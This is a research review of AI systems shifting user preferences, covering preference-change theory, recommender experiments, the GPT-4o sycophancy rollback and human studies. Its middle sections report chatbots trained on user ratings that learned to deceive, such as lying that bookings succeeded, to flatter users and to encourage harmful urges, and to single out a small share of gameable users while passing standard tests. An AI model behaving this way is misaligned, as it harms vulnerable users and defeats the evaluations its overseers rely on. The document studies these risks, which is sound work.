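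A designer could also add relevant facts that the model leaves out, such as whether the influence involves falsehoods or whether Diana signed up for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues answer that including everything relevant, and getting people to express it as rewards, would be very hard in practice. Even then, the designer would have to decide which facts make influence acceptable. The example therefore shows that someone has to supply the ethical judgment, not that a formal objective is impossible.

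Pettigrew (2019) expresses that judgment as weights in a theory of how people should decide when their values may change. As Carroll and colleagues describe the theory, a person should maximise a weighted average of their different selves' utility functions. If natural Bob has weight w, each step of inaction is worth 10w − 100(1 − w) and each step of exposure is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). Leaving him alone is better only if w is above about 0.65. With equal weights, the AI should expose him. Diana's numbers are the same, so nudging her while protecting Bob requires different weights for the two of them, which can't be derived from the numbers.

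Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory makes significant progress, but they doubt it settles how to choose the weights in practice. If the person revises the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. Suppose natural Bob gives his own scores a weight of 0.7, but influenced Bob would cut that weight to 0.3. An AI that used the latest weights would leave natural Bob alone and keep exposing influenced Bob. They also question whether weights and utilities are separate. When natural Bob gives exposure −100, he may already be taking into account how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist.

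### Replacing preferences with norms for assistants

Carroll also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024), which rejects the search for the right preferences to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach, which holds that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that maximising expected utility is the standard of rationality, and that an AI system should therefore satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

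"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which sometimes don't settle which option is better. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. A single reward function cannot represent this, because it gives every option a number, so one option must score higher or the two must tie.

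People's preferences change as they learn more, but also as they drift, deliberately take up new ways of life, and adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Their new preferences need not be better informed than the old ones, so an AI cannot simply aim for what they would want if they were well informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are also wary of averaging over a person's selves at different times, partly because this treats a person as a collection of moments rather than as someone with one life.

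They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the best answer. It allows their values to change in acceptable ways without manipulating them. It also respects other people and might refuse to help harm them.

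They argue that RLHF already works partly like this. Raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for their own lives, so their ratings are evidence about a standard for assistants.

Russell's first principle makes realising human preferences the machine's only objective. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replace that objective with the standards of a role. They keep much of the rest of Russell's approach, including an assistant that is uncertain about what the user wants and has to learn it. They cite the 2016 assistance game on this point. They also accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

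Russell defines preferences as rankings of complete futures, which can include how someone wants to be helped and how they want to change. This breadth narrows the gap between his view and that of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, though they consider such a ranking too unwieldy to guide an AI. Even if the ranking were usable, the two views would still disagree. When a person's considered ranking conflicts with what society expects of a good assistant, Russell's principle favours the ranking, at least when nobody else is affected, while theirs may favour the social norm.

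Under the proposal, the people who set the norms decide which changes are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they cannot give a definitive list. This may still be progress, because people can agree that lying to Bob is unacceptable without agreeing on how to weigh his two reward functions.

Norms alone would not remove incentives to influence the user either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward depends on the user's current instruction. If it adds up reward across instructions, it has a reason to persuade the user to give easier ones, just as real-time reward favours making the user easier to please. They tentatively propose an assistant with no preference about which instructions the user gives or when they change. It would do its best under each instruction without trying to steer the user towards another. They say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

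Later work has taken up the problem they identified without settling on their solution. IEAI (2026), a research brief on value alignment, repeats the criticism that most widely used AI systems equate following preferences with following values. By contrast, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) keeps individual preferences as the target but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving the users.

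### Newer tests of legitimate change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on DR-MDPs but argue that preferences have layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They want designers to govern how all of these develop. They think changes should be coherent and well grounded in evidence, and that the person should endorse them on reflection. Changes should also leave the person more capable and protected from manipulation. Their tests include limits on how far and how fast preferences may move.

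Layers could help distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana has long thought of herself as someone who exercises, a nudge serves a commitment she already has, whereas Bob has no such commitment to conspiracy theories. Someone would still have to decide how much weight each layer gets. Limits on the size and speed of changes can also block good ones, because recovery from an addiction can be large and sudden.

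*Who's in Charge?* (2026) has a more practical test, meant for real conversations with language models. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their own values. A reviewer can apply this test without knowing anyone's reward function. But it relies on the user's judgment after the change, and Pettigrew criticizes Paul and Sunstein for the same thing. A thoughtful and sincere conspiracy theorist could pass. Also requiring the user to approve of the change beforehand would exclude him, but it would exclude people who came to reject a prejudice they had once been determined to keep, too.

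Who controls the AI also matters. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) defends AI advisers designed around a person's aspirations and identity over time against Queloz's objection that others could use them to manipulate people who have less power. Lang replies that the design would rule out outside interference if developers honoured it. But Carroll and colleagues expect AI companies' economic incentives to conflict often with users' well-being, which is a reason to doubt that developers would honour it.

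## Experiments with simulated users and evidence from real ones

Carroll's theorem leaves open whether real AI systems can make people easier to please. Between 2022 and 2024 he co-wrote three empirical studies that bear on this, two with simulated users and one with real ones. The systems they tested are now old, so their numbers are only of historical interest. Evidence about more recent assistants comes from 2025 and 2026.

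### Predicting what a recommender will do to its users

Ideally, a company would know how a new recommender will change people before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating this from records the company already has.

The records show which items the recommender offered at each step and which one the user picked, but not the user's preferences. The researchers therefore have to assume a choice model, a rule that links preferences to picks. They assume that items are more engaging the better they match the user's preferences, and that users pick more engaging items more often. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. The choice model turns that estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit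 users' actual picks.

The researchers can then use the model to simulate future interactions. At each step, the network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender offers a list, and the model simulates the user's choice. The list and the choice join the history for the next step. Many such runs forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They choose two courses of development that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them. In the first, preferences stay where they started. In the second, preferences develop as they would if a recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. (Derek's case showed how a baseline of this second kind can still favour harmful influence.)

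To measure a departure, they take the engagement from a user's picks under the preferences the user now has, and subtract what the same picks would earn under the safe preferences. The difference is large when someone has come to enjoy things they would otherwise not have cared for. Subtracting this penalty from engagement, for both baselines, and rescaling gives the training objective:

E[ r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜ*) ]

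Here r(u) is the engagement from the item picked at step t, evaluated under preferences u. The user's current preferences are uₜ, the original ones are u₀, and uₜ* are the preferences the user would have had by step t with the random recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty, and all three terms had equal weight in the experiments. In the 2024 paper's terms, the objective adds up real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward.

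The test used simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle and started near 130°. Users picked less randomly in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there. The table gives average totals per user, and "short horizon" means the system planned one step ahead.

| System | Engagement | Same picks judged by original preferences | Same picks judged by random-recommender preferences |
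|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, and it drove users into one narrow region of the circle. What users picked along the way had about zero value by their original preferences. The short-horizon system pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

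The penalty kept users of the long-horizon system much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the simplest system's 5.71. A company probably wouldn't accept that loss without some outside pressure.

Those systems trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would rather train on the learned model, to avoid experimenting on people. When the researchers did this, the penalty still worked and reduced engagement by 14%. But the learned model badly overestimated the bottom-line score of the unpenalised long-horizon system under random-recommender preferences, putting it at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones, but it missed much of the shift it was meant to detect.

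These results depend on how the researchers built the simulated users. They took the rule for changing preferences from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy, and they acknowledge choosing a setting where a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect and reduce such shifts if real people are roughly like the simulated users, but not that recommenders shift real people's preferences.

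### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

Two years later, the same worry applied to chatbots, because companies had begun to train them on ratings from their own users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best and worst conversations and repeated the cycle.

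| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge the user already has | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Good news, since the user can't see that the booking failed | To lie that it succeeded, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Advice that led to an experience the user enjoyed | To leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
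| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The study provides little evidence that chatbots learn to change what people want. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot wins approval by endorsing what the user already wants or believes. In the booking setting, it mostly creates a false belief. That counts as influence in a DR-MDP, where θ includes beliefs, but the user still wants the ticket. Only the risky-action setting has an undecided user whom the chatbot pushes towards a choice that raises its later ratings. The researchers specified in that simulation that the user would enjoy the harmful action, and they call this setup unrealistic.

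In the first experiments, every user could be won over by harmful means. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice instead. Even when only 2% were "gameable" (could still be won over by harmful means), the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while treating the other 98% properly. These descriptions hinted that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users looked the same as the original model.

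To reduce the harm, the researchers mixed standard safety data into the training data. This did little, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total, though it improved the chatbot's scores on those tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking. It told one user who wanted film festival tickets that watching so many subtitles could be tiring. Filtering probably worked poorly because the chatbot could still learn from borderline conversations that the second model let through.

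In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) said that every remedy the team tried had failed, a stronger claim than the one in the paper. He compared the problem to whack-a-mole, because removing one manipulative behaviour leaves the incentive in place, so a subtler one may take over.

The study involved no real users, and it hardly tests the claim that longer horizons make influence more worthwhile, because its conversations were one or two steps long. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to a weak training method.

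### What Twitter users said they wanted

The third study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), audited Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see more like it.

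Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted. This is consistent with Russell's principle that behaviour is the source of information about preferences, since answering a survey is behaviour too. But a machine that learns only from clicks and replies would get some preferences wrong even if those preferences never changed.

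Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The re-ranked tweets were less angry and less partisan, mostly because there were fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Showing people what they say they want may therefore confirm the views they already hold.

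The audit didn't test whether the ranking changes people. Participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side just after reading the algorithm's political tweets, but the researchers didn't check whether this lasted. Milli and colleagues point to a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility after up to three months. Neither study could measure how ranking changes what everyone posts.

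### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Something close to the user-feedback experiment happened at scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

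OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests missed the problem, much as the standard tests had missed it in the simulation. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction. The company has since promised to let such concerns block a release, even when the trial numbers look good.

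The episode supports the part of the simulation about winning approval. It isn't a clean test, because several changes were introduced at once, and it provides no evidence about whether users' preferences changed. Unlike the 2% result, in which the simulated chatbot behaved well with nearly everyone, this sycophancy was broad enough for people to notice within days.

Carroll, then at Berkeley, commented on this in The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025). He said he had known about the economic incentives but hadn't expected major labs to adopt the practice so soon, given "the clear risks". He also thought that harm from chatbots could be harder to find than harm from social media, where views and likes are public. He said nobody outside the company could tell if a chatbot misbehaved with only a small fraction of users.

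### Do assistants change real users?

The most direct evidence of a preference shift comes from Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Working with OpenAI, they asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. 981 participants said before and after the 28 days whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a human.

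In the personal-topics group, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among people who chose their own topics, the share choosing AI rose from 24.9% to 34.4%. The non-personal group barely changed. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is fairly good evidence that the personal conversations caused the shift. But the researchers excluded many of the 2,539 people who enrolled for using the chatbot too little, so people who disliked talking to it may be missing from the results. The study also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

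Shi and colleagues also report two shorter experiments in which people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Based on the participant numbers, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had wanted an AI to begin with, so most of the gap seems to come from people who became keener on humans after talking to a stranger. However, the questions before and after were not quite the same.

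Participants who talked to the AI also came to think it was better at emotional support than they had expected. Some may still want a good listener, as they did before, and have only changed their minds about where to find one. Carroll's definition counts this as influence, though many people would call it learning.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how agreeable the AI was, which Shi's team didn't do. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group showed two small effects. The gap between their inclination to ask AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also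 less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

Attitudes towards other people can also shift. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic answers raised people's ratings of how right they were in a conflict by about 1.1 points. The answers also lowered people's willingness to repair the conflict by about half a point and raised their willingness to use the AI again by about the same amount.

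Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, told a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. When it argued for leniency, average ratings of how immoral an act was fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and stood at 6.8 two weeks later. Only 53 people took part. The chatbot argued for leniency whenever someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness whenever it was below, so any ordinary drift of ratings towards the middle would look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues say further analyses rule this out, but a larger study that chose the chatbot's side at random would be more convincing.

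Real users seem to reward the same behaviour as simulated ones. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best. A company that trains on approval should expect sycophancy. The shift that Shi and colleagues found could also be profitable, since someone who prefers to discuss personal matters with an AI will probably use it more.

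The simulations and the human studies differ most in the size of the changes they found and in what caused them. The 2022 long-horizon recommender moved nearly all its simulated users into one region, while weeks of conversation moved real people by a fraction of a point or by around ten percentage points. In the studies of sycophancy and moral persuasion, the researchers told the chatbot how to behave. None of these experiments trained a system on real people's approval and then checked whether it had learned to change those people, so the incentive in Carroll's theorem remains untested on real users.

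Small average effects don't rule out serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users were as vulnerable as the gameable users in the simulation, a study of 981 people would include about twenty of them, too few to change its averages much. Researchers would probably need companies' conversation records to find them.
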